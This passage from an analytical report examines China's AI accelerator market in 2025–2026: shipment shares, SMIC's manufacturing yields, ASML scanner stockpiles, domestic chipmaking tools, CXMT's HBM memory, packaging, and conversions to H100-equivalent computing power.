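| Total | about 1,900,000 | about 2,010,000 | about +100,000 |

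The smaller suppliers together added more accelerators than Huawei did. The underlying percentages are rounded, which could shift the result by about 30,000 either way, but that isn't enough to change the order. "All others" includes the American company AMD, which shipped about 160,000 cards in China in 2025. AMD's sales could account for some of the increase but hardly most of it, since nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers IDC tracks shipped more than they had the year before.

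These shipments are good evidence that the gains have spread beyond Huawei, but weaker evidence of momentum. Huawei must have shipped about 500,000 units in the second half of 2025 to reach its total for that year, so the 572,000 it shipped in the first half of 2026 was an increase of only 12% or slightly more. T-Head shipped 133,000, almost exactly half its 2025 total. Cambricon and Kunlunxin did much better, each shipping well above its 2025 half-year average. IDC expects the total market to grow 19% in 2026, to about 4.8 million units. To reach that, suppliers would need to ship about 2.75 million units in the second half, 37% more than in the first.

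In the same figures, Nvidia alone accounts for the decline in GPU shipments. Without Nvidia, GPU shipments more than doubled, from about 130,000 to 313,000, while custom chips grew by 80%. Radar Digital points out that shipments of other accelerators overtook GPUs, but that doesn't necessarily mean Chinese buyers have come to prefer custom designs. Buyers were leaving Nvidia, and many of them went to Huawei, which sells a custom design. The younger GPU firms grew faster than the custom-chip suppliers, although they started from a much smaller base and the GPU total without Nvidia also includes AMD's sales.

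These calculations rely on Radar Digital's account of IDC's report, and one figure in that account looks wrong. It attributes 95% of the custom chips to Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon, but the shares it gives for the four companies add up to about 87%.

### Why estimates of the domestic share differ

IDC's figures for early 2026 put the Chinese share of the market between half and two thirds. Huawei and the four next-largest Chinese suppliers have 47%, and Moore Threads, which shipped at least 50,000 units, brings the total to about 50%. Nvidia has 34%, so the Chinese share could be at most 66%, and only if AMD and every other foreign company sold nothing. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) gives a figure in the same range. Other estimates vary widely.

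| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Accelerators shipped | 41% | 50–66%, first half |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | AI servers | 66% | 79%, forecast |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Domestic market for AI accelerators | | 90%, forecast |
| Morgan Stanley, October 2026 | "Self-sufficiency" in AI chips | 35% | 45%, forecast |

Deng reports TrendForce's June forecast that Chinese chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon will have 56% of the market in 2026, and that Chinese internet companies' own custom chips will have 23%, up from 20%. Counting only the suppliers' chips therefore puts the Chinese share at little more than half. The August forecast comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which also cites an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Nvidia's share would fall from 66% in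 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 8% in 2026.

One might put the differences down to forecasting, but the estimates already disagree about 2025, which was over when the researchers made them. Each forecast of Chinese shipments comes with a growth rate, so it is possible to work back to the number its makers started from. TrendForce expects 5 million high-end chips in 2026, up 83%, by Zhang's account. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* expects 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators, up 136%. Their figures for 2025 must have been

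5,000,000 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 2,730,000

2,123,000 ÷ 2.36 ≈ 900,000

IDC's figure for the same year was 1.65 million. DIGITIMES's figure may be lower because it excludes weaker accelerators. TrendForce also counts only high-end products, yet its figure is a million higher than IDC's total. It may be counting something different, such as processors where IDC counts cards, since one card can carry more than one processor.

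Some of the gap between TrendForce's 66% for 2025 and IDC's 41% could come from counting servers rather than chips, if Chinese and foreign servers hold different numbers of accelerators. For example, if a country buys 1,000 servers with eight foreign accelerators each and 2,000 servers with four domestic ones each, domestic suppliers have two thirds of the servers but half of the accelerators.

**Units and revenue.** If an American accelerator cost twice as much as a Chinese one in 2025, the Chinese share of 41% by units would have been 26% by revenue. Prices also vary widely among Chinese companies. Cambricon's revenue for the first half of 2026 comes to about 60,000 yuan per accelerator, and Moore Threads' to at most 35,000, though both companies also sell other products. Morgan Stanley's low figures for self-sufficiency would make sense if the bank measures it by value, but Southern Metropolis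 Daily, which reports the figures, doesn't define the term. The bank expects self-sufficiency to jump to 68% in 2027 and reach 95% in 2030, as more advanced factories and Chinese-made memory come into use.

**What counts as an Nvidia sale.** Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero, yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the half-year that included that month. IDC has not specified which Nvidia products these were, as ifeng's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026) notes. Excluding Nvidia would raise the Chinese share in IDC's count from at least 50% to at least 75%, close to TrendForce's June forecast. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that Nvidia's share was hard to measure but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia, based on the data Huawei could see.

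IDC's count is the best of these for following the market over time, because it covers a period that has already ended and the same firm produced the figures for both years. Tom's Hardware labels a table of 2025 shipments as TrendForce's, but the numbers are the ones Reuters took from IDC, so the table doesn't independently confirm IDC's estimate. IDC counts units, so an accelerator from Moore Threads or Hygon adds as much to the total as a much faster one from Nvidia.

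All these estimates are shares of what Chinese buyers obtained, so they are a poor guide to how much those buyers wanted. According to figures Zhang cites from Dadao Times Think Tank, a Chinese research group, Chinese companies provided about 6% of world supply in the first half of 2026, while China accounted for an estimated 20% to 30% of world demand. On those figures, Chinese designers would have to sell three to five times as much to meet China's demand without imports.

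## Factories, tools and memory

To sell three to five times as many accelerators, Chinese designers need a manufacturer, which for most of them is SMIC. SMIC needs chipmaking machines, and its processors need memory and packaging before anyone can use them. Foreign companies led the world in all of these steps when the controls began in October 2022, and they still do. Chinese suppliers have made the most headway against them in etching and deposition machines, and the least in lithography and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

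### SMIC and the 7-nanometre node

SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without a single EUV machine, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). It uses immersion DUV scanners, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Physics limits how closely such a machine can space lines in one exposure:

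closest spacing = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture) = 193 ÷ (2 × 1.35) ≈ 71 nanometres

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and the water helps raise it to as much as 1.35. The finest wires in a typical 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart. (Node names stopped being literal measurements long ago.) EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print those wires in a single exposure.

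SMIC gets below 71 nanometres by building one layer from several patterns. In the simplest method, the scanner prints every other wire and then prints the rest in the gaps. Another method is to print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and etch away the original, which leaves two thinner lines. Repeating the process, known as quadruple patterning, turns one line into four. In American Affairs, Triolo names quadruple patterning as one reason for SMIC's progress since 2022. It shifts some of the work from the scanner to deposition and etching machines, which Chinese companies are much better at making than scanners.

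A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on a DUV machine, and that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

The extra exposures also lower the yield. Suppose that 12 layers need three extra exposures each, and that every extra exposure spoils just 1% of the chips. The share that survives all 36 is

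0.99³⁶ ≈ 70%

before any of the ordinary losses. At the 5-nanometre node the penalty is worse. The American Enterprise Institute puts SMIC's costs there at 40–50% above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

### Why large chips suffer most

Low yields hurt AI accelerators more than other products because their dies are so big. A simple model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins the die it hits. Then

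usable dies = dies that fit × e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The table applies this to a standard 300-millimetre wafer, with invented die sizes and defect rates.

| Die | Dies that fit | Usable at 0.2 defects per cm² | Usable at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 100 mm² | 640 | 524 | 579 |
| AI processor, 800 mm² | 65 | 13 | 29 |

The AI processor die is eight times as large as the phone processor die, but at the higher defect rate a wafer yields only one-fortieth as many working AI dies. Halving the defect rate increases the supply of phone processors by only 10% but more than doubles the supply of AI processors. A foundry can therefore do decent business in phone processors with a process that is close to useless for AI processors.

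SMIC seems to be in this position with its newest process, N+3, which some trade press reports call 5-nanometre-class. In early 2026 Triolo was still repeating rumours that any such chips came from TSMC through third parties. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyse them, largely settled the matter in March. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on N+3 with DUV machines. It also concluded that yields would be too low for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger.

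Accelerators therefore still depend mainly on SMIC's 7-nanometre processes, and published estimates of their yield vary widely. Triolo says that roughly 60 Ascend dies fit on a wafer and that reportedly fewer than ten are good, a yield of 15% at most. He also cites the analyst TP Huang, who assumes 30 good dies per wafer, or 50%.

Estimates of capacity are no firmer. Triolo thinks SMIC has enough ASML machines for about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, split evenly between two factories in Shanghai. Hua Hong, another foundry, and Huawei's own factories could bring the Chinese total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026. He then relays Huang's calculation of the most AI chips China could make in a year:

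100,000 wafers × 30 good dies = 3,000,000

This calculation assumes 100,000 wafers for the whole year, but Triolo expects China to process close to that many in a month. At 30 good dies per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would give 36 million chips a year, many times what Chinese companies sell.

Huawei's target shows the same mismatch. The American Enterprise Institute says Huawei wants 1.6 million dies in 2026. That would take about 53,000 wafers at 30 good dies per wafer, or 178,000 at nine. At 70,000 wafers a month, SMIC could process 840,000 a year, so even at the lower yield Huawei's accelerators would use only about a fifth of its capacity. Phone and server processors also need wafers, but probably not all the remaining capacity. SMIC may be running far fewer wafers than its machines allow, or a shortage of something else, such as memory, may be limiting accelerator production.

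This year is the first real test of whether SMIC can supply accelerators. Most of the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025 still used TSMC dies, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and Huawei's stock of those dies is now running out. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a summary from the Central European research institute CEIAS, puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC.

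### The stockpile of ASML scanners

China has stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools, of which an estimated 270 are ASML scanners capable of 7-nanometre production (Shilov, 2026, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). It bought many of them after the controls began. China's share of ASML's immersion system shipments rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the news site SpaceWar's report on a US congressional investigation. ASML shipped 129 of these systems worldwide in 2024, so about 90 went to China. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft also put the peak at up to 90 scanners a year (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026, *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években*).

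Most of this trade was legal. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the report on the investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says governments barred certain Chinese companies from buying some advanced DUV equipment but allowed sales to the rest of the country. Some buyers were substitutes for restricted companies, and Washington restricted them only later, possibly in December 2024. Triolo believes Huawei's new factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan use ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024, some probably bought through third parties.

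The Netherlands also moved slowly, extending its controls on advanced immersion machines only in September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute describes the delay as a two-year window for stockpiling. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that the Dutch government revoked ASML's export licences for two newer models that month, after many of these machines had shipped. ASML's sales to China rose from €7.2 billion in 2023 to €10.2 billion in 2024.

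The stockpile is probably large enough that blocking new sales would take a while to hurt. By the American Enterprise Institute's figures, one of these machines could in theory make 2.4 million exposures a year. If a wafer needs about 100 exposures, the machines from 2024 alone could handle

90 × 2,400,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 2,200,000 wafers a year

or more than twice SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Real machines fall well short of the theoretical rate, and many of these went to memory makers and to factories for older nodes. Still, SMIC does not look short of scanners.

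Washington and its allies have more leverage over maintenance. The machines need specialised servicing about every six months, and ASML's own staff often do it. ASML may carry out basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that would improve performance much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban both sales and servicing. Chinese engineers would presumably learn to keep some of the machines running, but already low yields would probably fall in the meantime.

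SMIC has partly replaced TSMC as the manufacturer for Chinese chip designers. Export controls drove these customers to SMIC, but gaps in the controls let it buy the machines it needed to serve them. Stricter controls in 2022 could have kept out most of those 90 scanners, along with many from 2023.

### Etching and deposition

Chinese toolmakers now make machines for most chipmaking steps other than lithography. CSIS reported that they hold 40% of their home market for etching and film-deposition machines.

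| Machine | Main Chinese makers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in factories at the end of 2024, and Naura says it has 3,000 |
| Film deposition | Naura, SiCarrier | Naura is the strongest domestic supplier |
| Furnaces | Naura | Reportedly 60% of some types on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines |
| Dry DUV lithography | SMEE | Machines for less demanding layers and older nodes |
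| Immersion DUV lithography | Aishengna | About five machines planned for 2026 |
| Lithography for packaging | AMIES | Delivered its 500th machine in August 2025 |

Chamber counts overstate the number of etching machines, since each machine usually has several chambers, but they do show that the products are in use outside the laboratory. YMTC and CXMT, China's two main memory makers, use AMEC's most advanced etching machines in high-volume production. AMEC also markets these machines for making processors at 5 nanometres and smaller.

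The memory makers are the best evidence that the controls themselves helped Chinese toolmakers. YMTC, which makes the NAND flash that stores files on phones and computers, has worked without new American machines or servicing since 2022. CXMT lost access to both in January 2025. The two companies could once make American and Japanese suppliers compete for their business. Now they have to make Chinese machines work, and Triolo says this experience has moved the toolmakers AMEC and Naura from copying foreign designs to improving their own. He expects the gains to carry over from memory to processors, which are somewhat harder to make.

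NAND memory suits Chinese toolmakers unusually well. Its capacity comes from stacking layers vertically, so making it depends more on etching deep, narrow holes than on printing very fine lines. Triolo reports that YMTC already has a "fully domestic" advanced NAND line, though this may not include the lithography machines, since few Chinese ones exist.

SiCarrier is harder to assess. It says most of China's advanced factories use its machines or are testing them, but Triolo considers its claimed scale, revenue and customers unverified and its strength mainly symbolic so far. In a widely shared video in October 2025, a Shenzhen official promised a big surprise from SiCarrier at an exhibition in the city, probably the one Ruwitch visited. Many in the industry hoped for news about EUV and were disappointed. The media also linked new design software to SiCarrier and treated it as an advance in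 chipmaking, but the software was for circuit boards. One Chinese commentator accused the company and the city of trying to inflate the value of SiCarrier's future shares.

SiCarrier is important partly because Huawei and the city of Shenzhen back it, and because it tests machines at Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen factory that makes chips for Huawei's network of suppliers. Triolo expected Pengxinwei to struggle at first even with 14-nanometre production and to add a limited amount of 7-nanometre capacity by late 2026.

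Chinese companies have partly replaced foreign suppliers of etching and deposition equipment. Much of this shift is due to the export controls, along with Beijing's demand that new factories buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

### Chinese scanners

Nothing comparable has happened in lithography. SMEE, the Shanghai company that Beijing long relied on, was due to finish a 28-nanometre immersion scanner in late 2022. According to Triolo, the first Chinese system reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025. The work has since moved between several companies. SMEE now concentrates on dry machines, which don't use water and can't print such fine patterns. Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate, took the lead on immersion.

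In July 2026 Reuters identified Shanghai Aishengna as the new leader in China's development of immersion chipmaking tools, in a report carried by the Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The state-owned company has seven billion yuan of registered capital, no website, and teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It reportedly plans to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. Euronext's *China's chip tool push* (2026) reported that ASML's shares fell by about a tenth in two days.

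The investors overreacted if they expected Chinese competition soon. Twenty-five machines over two years is well under a third of what China bought from ASML in 2024. Reuters' source said the Aishengna machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. Chipmakers also need evidence that a scanner will align its patterns accurately over thousands of wafers, which five new machines can't yet have provided.

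*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, treats the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had just predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. Five machines aren't commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, though 20 machines in 2027 would make it look too cautious.

The design is also old. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares Yuliangsheng's scanner to a model that ASML designed in 2008 for 32-nanometre chips. SMIC might get it working in 28-nanometre production by 2027, but going below 10 nanometres would take a redesigned scanner and several more years. SMIC has little reason to hurry, because it already has ASML machines for the critical layers of its 7-nanometre chips. The gaps in the controls may have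 slowed substitution in this case, because they meant SMIC did not have to risk relying on a Chinese product.

China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 but only 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026, probably because Chinese buyers had already stocked up and ASML's other customers were buying more. Substitution by Chinese scanners can't explain the fall, since Aishengna had not yet delivered any.

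### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to CSIS, former ASML engineers built it with parts from older ASML EUV machines that China had obtained second-hand. Triolo also thinks the team reused ASML parts, but probably not parts specific to EUV, because it had no spare EUV machine to take apart.

The most difficult parts of an EUV machine have no equivalent in a DUV one. A DUV scanner focuses light through lenses, but almost every material absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine has to use mirrors and work in a vacuum. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, and the debris can dirty the mirrors. An engineer could reuse the stages that move the wafer, and much of the automation, from an old DUV machine, but not the light source or the mirrors.

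Triolo thinks the Shenzhen team has very likely produced some EUV light, though industry observers have seen no independent proof. Making light is still a long way from printing chips. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main difficulty is getting all the parts to work together, because each one produces heat, vibration or contamination that can disturb the others. ASML's engineers learned to manage these disturbances over decades, and much of what they know isn't written down. For example, one engineer felt a slight warp in a cooling hose and so caught a fault that was about to stop a machine.

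A working scanner would also need suppliers of its own:

- Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, comes mainly from a few Japanese companies.
- Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the machines that apply and develop EUV photoresist.
- Two or three companies in the world make the blank plates for EUV masks, which carry the pattern.
- The advanced machines that write patterns onto those masks come from a very small group led by IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and Japan's NuFlare.

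In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published any evidence. Gilli and colleagues think that even a complete machine would help China less than people fear. China's record with DUV supports this view. Chinese companies have had hundreds of ASML's immersion scanners, some for years, and have still not matched a type of machine that ASML was selling in the late 2000s.

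Reuters' sources don't expect working EUV production before 2030. In Triolo's best case, Huawei's network makes limited numbers of chips below 5 nanometres in 2027, but this depends on unverified reports that SiCarrier has had the prototype since early 2025. Chinese companies have not replaced foreign lithography at any advanced node. The controls clearly motivated the EUV project, though much of its early progress came from second-hand parts and former ASML staff.

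### Memory for accelerators

An AI model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the accelerator has to read the parts of the model it is using from memory. Take a model that uses 100 gigabytes of numbers for each piece. For a single user, the H200's bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second allows at most

4,800 ÷ 100 = 48 pieces a second

If its memory were a tenth as fast, the H200 would produce fewer than five, however quickly its processor did arithmetic, so designers pay for HBM. HBM manufacturers start with DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. They make vertical connections through each die and bond eight or 12 dies into a stack.

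CXMT is the only company in mainland China with a well-documented route to making HBM in quantity. The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city of Hefei founded it in 2016 (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). Hefei's investment vehicles provided about 80% of the first-phase funding. CXMT licensed the patents of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Its ordinary memory business therefore owes more to long-term city funding and foreign expertise than to the export controls.

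HBM has been much harder. Wang and colleagues estimated in June that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-high HBM3 stacks were good and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly, for a combined yield of

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

Taller stacks lower the yield further. If 70% of eight-high stacks survive, each die is added successfully about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would survive, and the combined yield would drop to about 20%, even if the dies themselves were no harder to make.

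CXMT is nonetheless moving to a newer generation, HBM3E. In August 2026 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that production had begun in small quantities. Those were probably samples, because in late October Reuters' sources still expected limited production to start within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites the same sources as putting CXMT's yield at 20–30%, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT has to make roughly three times as many chips for the same usable output. One of the sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. It will probably also cost more than comparable foreign memory.

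No company would normally launch a product like that, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese accelerator makers can't get enough advanced memory to raise their output. Since the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, these companies have bought some HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and another designer, Iluvatar CoreX, raised their accelerator prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

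Chinese companies have several unofficial sources of HBM. Huawei was still using a stock of older South Korean HBM in early 2026, according to Triolo. Wang and colleagues describe companies that re-export HBM through offices or partners in third countries. Some ship it inside partly assembled modules that don't count as finished processors under the rules, and Chinese companies then remove the memory and put it on their own chips. Wang and colleagues believe Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it, so the fact that CXMT has found its first customers is stronger evidence that HBM is scarce than that CXMT's product is good.

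### CXMT's record quarter

CXMT's revenue reached 118.71 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 613% from a year earlier, Zhang reported. That growth rate implies revenue of about 16.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025.

Most of the increase came from prices. By the figures of Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average price rose 68% in the last quarter of 2025 and another 57% in the first quarter of 2026:

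1.68 × 1.57 ≈ 2.6

Revenue roughly tripled over those two quarters, so the amount of memory CXMT sold can't have grown by much more than 15–20%. Later volumes are less certain, but even if CXMT sold 50% more memory in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, its average price must have risen almost fivefold to explain the rest of the revenue growth.

AI data centres have caused a worldwide shortage of DRAM, and every memory maker has gained from it. CXMT's operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter was below those of SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. CXMT's chief executive credited its third-quarter results to higher prices amid the shortage, as well as to extra capacity and a faster start-up of its factories.

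Substitution did play some part. MERICS found that China's share of the global memory market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mainly because of CXMT, and by the second quarter of 2026 CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue. But CXMT's share of memory shipments is growing much more slowly than its revenue. Wang and colleagues expect that share to rise from 9% worldwide in 2025 to 12% in 2027. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* took a 2,850% jump in Chinese chipmakers' first-half profits as a sign that Beijing's efforts were starting to work. Given what happened at CXMT, memory prices probably account for a good part of the jump.

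Conventional memory, rather than HBM, made up about 99% of CXMT's sales in 2025. The shortage gives CXMT a reason to keep making mostly conventional memory, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT could process each month at the end of 2025 were for HBM. They expect around 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they think the government will push CXMT to make more HBM.

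Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus for CXMT's July 2026 stock market listing, although Triolo had written beforehand that the proceeds would explicitly support it. The prospectus allocates the planned 29.5 billion yuan to production lines, upgrades and research for DRAM in general. This may not matter much now. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter alone was four times the planned proceeds, so it can probably pay for an HBM programme if it or Beijing wants one.

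Chinese production has partly replaced foreign supply of ordinary DRAM but not of HBM, for which accelerator makers have relied on stockpiles and irregular imports. The controls have created customers desperate for CXMT's HBM, much as they did for Chinese etching machines, but they have also cut CXMT off from American equipment that would have helped it raise its yield.

### Packaging

An accelerator's processor and memory have to sit very close together because ordinary circuit-board wiring is too coarse for the thousands of connections between them. Manufacturers usually mount them side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very fine wires. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* says that China's access to such packaging, HBM and advanced processor manufacturing is still severely constrained.

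Wang and colleagues are less worried about packaging, at least for memory. They think CXMT should find assembly more manageable than making good dies, because packaging companies face fewer export restrictions. One of them, Tongfu Microelectronics, has worked with CXMT for some time. CXMT is also building its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, which it aimed to start up by late 2026. The two assessments mostly concern different jobs, so Tongfu can be competent at stacking memory while China remains short of production lines that join the stacks to a large processor.

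Chinese companies can make more of the equipment for packaging than for processors. The patterns in packaging are much coarser, so a packaging line doesn't need anything like an EUV machine, and AMIES already sells lithography machines for this work. AMIES split off from SMEE and is half owned by SiCarrier.

Good packaging could also make up for some of SMIC's low yields. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which SMIC doubles its capacity and Huawei combines smaller dies. The earlier yield model shows the attraction. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer gives 13 usable dies of 800 square millimetres. If the designer splits each processor into four dies of 200 square millimetres, 306 fit on the wafer and about 205 of them work:

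205 ÷ 4 ≈ 51 processors

That is nearly four times as many from the same wafer. The finished processor will be somewhat slower and use more power because data has to travel between the dies. Some packages will also fail, but even a 30% failure rate would leave 36 good processors.

Packaging is the step where China has the best chance of managing without foreign suppliers, and it has partly done so already. This is partly because the controls cut off TSMC's service, and partly because China already had an established packaging industry. But failures at this stage can waste scarce memory. A foundry can test a small die and discard it cheaply, whereas a complete accelerator that fails may have several stacks of HBM bonded to it, which are much harder for a Chinese company to replace.

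## How much useful computing the domestic chips supply

IDC's unit counts are a good guide to who is winning orders, but they don't reliably indicate how much computing power buyers get, because that also depends on the chip model.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, analysts usually divide its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The research group Epoch AI uses this method in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, a detailed study of Huawei's output. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its speed on 16-bit numbers with the H100's:

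752 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.76

The table does the same for Huawei's other main chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the specifications of the older ones. Memory bandwidth is in terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) per second.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 1.6 |
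| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | 8.0 |

IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2026 but did not break them down by model. If they were all 910Cs, they were worth 435,000 H100s, and if they were all 950PRs, 289,000. The truth is probably in between. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs over the whole year, and Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter. Assuming the same split between the first two in the first half gives

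572,000 × (0.64 × 0.51 + 0.36 × 0.76) ≈ 340,000

The uncertainty is much greater for the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the same count. If they were all H20s, at 0.15 H100-equivalents each, they supplied about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all B300s, they supplied 1.7 million. So Huawei provided between a fifth and three times as much computing power as Nvidia.

The smaller Chinese designers look weaker on this measure. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that nine of them, including T-Head and Kunlunxin, had sold about 1.2 million chips by early 2026, nearly as many as the 1.25 million Ascends that Huawei had sold. But those chips amounted to only 204,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Huawei's 701,000. Their average chip therefore had less than a third of the computing power of the average Ascend. The smaller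 firms added more chips than Huawei over the past year, but probably much less computing power.

### Memory, networking and software

The H20 shows how misleading H100-equivalents can be. It counts as only 0.15, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference.

Inference has two stages, prefill and then decode. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it writes the answer piece by piece, so memory bandwidth matters more. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it memory half as fast as the 910C's, probably because HBM was scarce. The 950DT has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 950PR but the same processor, so the two chips count equally in H100-equivalents even though they suit different stages. The 950DT may even match the B300 on bandwidth per dollar. This assumes, as Epoch AI does, that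 Huawei will charge about $20,000 for it, half the price of a B300.

Large models run across many chips, which spend part of their time waiting for one another's results. Nvidia links 72 chips so that all of them can exchange data at once, at 0.9 terabytes per second each. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips in the same way, at 0.4 terabytes per second each. Huawei's next system, due in the last quarter of 2026, will connect 8,192 Ascend 950s, but data travelling between distant chips will share connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how serious the congestion is. The design could suit models that divide their work among many specialised parts, provided the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

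Software is the hardest of these to measure. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek put the 910C's performance at 60% of an H100's, compared with 76% on paper, which suggests reducing Huawei's totals by about a fifth. If the 950PR loses as much, the 340,000 H100-equivalents from early 2026 provided the useful computing of about 270,000 H100s.

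In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that covers memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. By this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of research summaries. For most of China's supply, analysts have still published estimates only in H100-equivalents.

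### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based the estimate on how much memory Huawei could obtain:

- 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, which CXMT could supply
- 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

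Using the figures in the table, these chips come to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Nvidia will make roughly 25 times as much computing power.

The stockpile is the least certain part of this estimate, because it is the difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of about 13 million stacks, each holding 16 gigabytes, then subtracts what its chips used up in late 2024 and 2025:

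166.4 − 121.6 = 44.8 million gigabytes

That is enough for 280,000 910Cs, after allowing for chips that fail in packaging. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead, it would have enough left for only 150,000.

To match the estimate, Huawei would also have to ship about 930,000 accelerators in the second half of the year, over 60% more than the 572,000 it shipped in the first half. Weak demand is unlikely to be the obstacle. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling the chips abroad.

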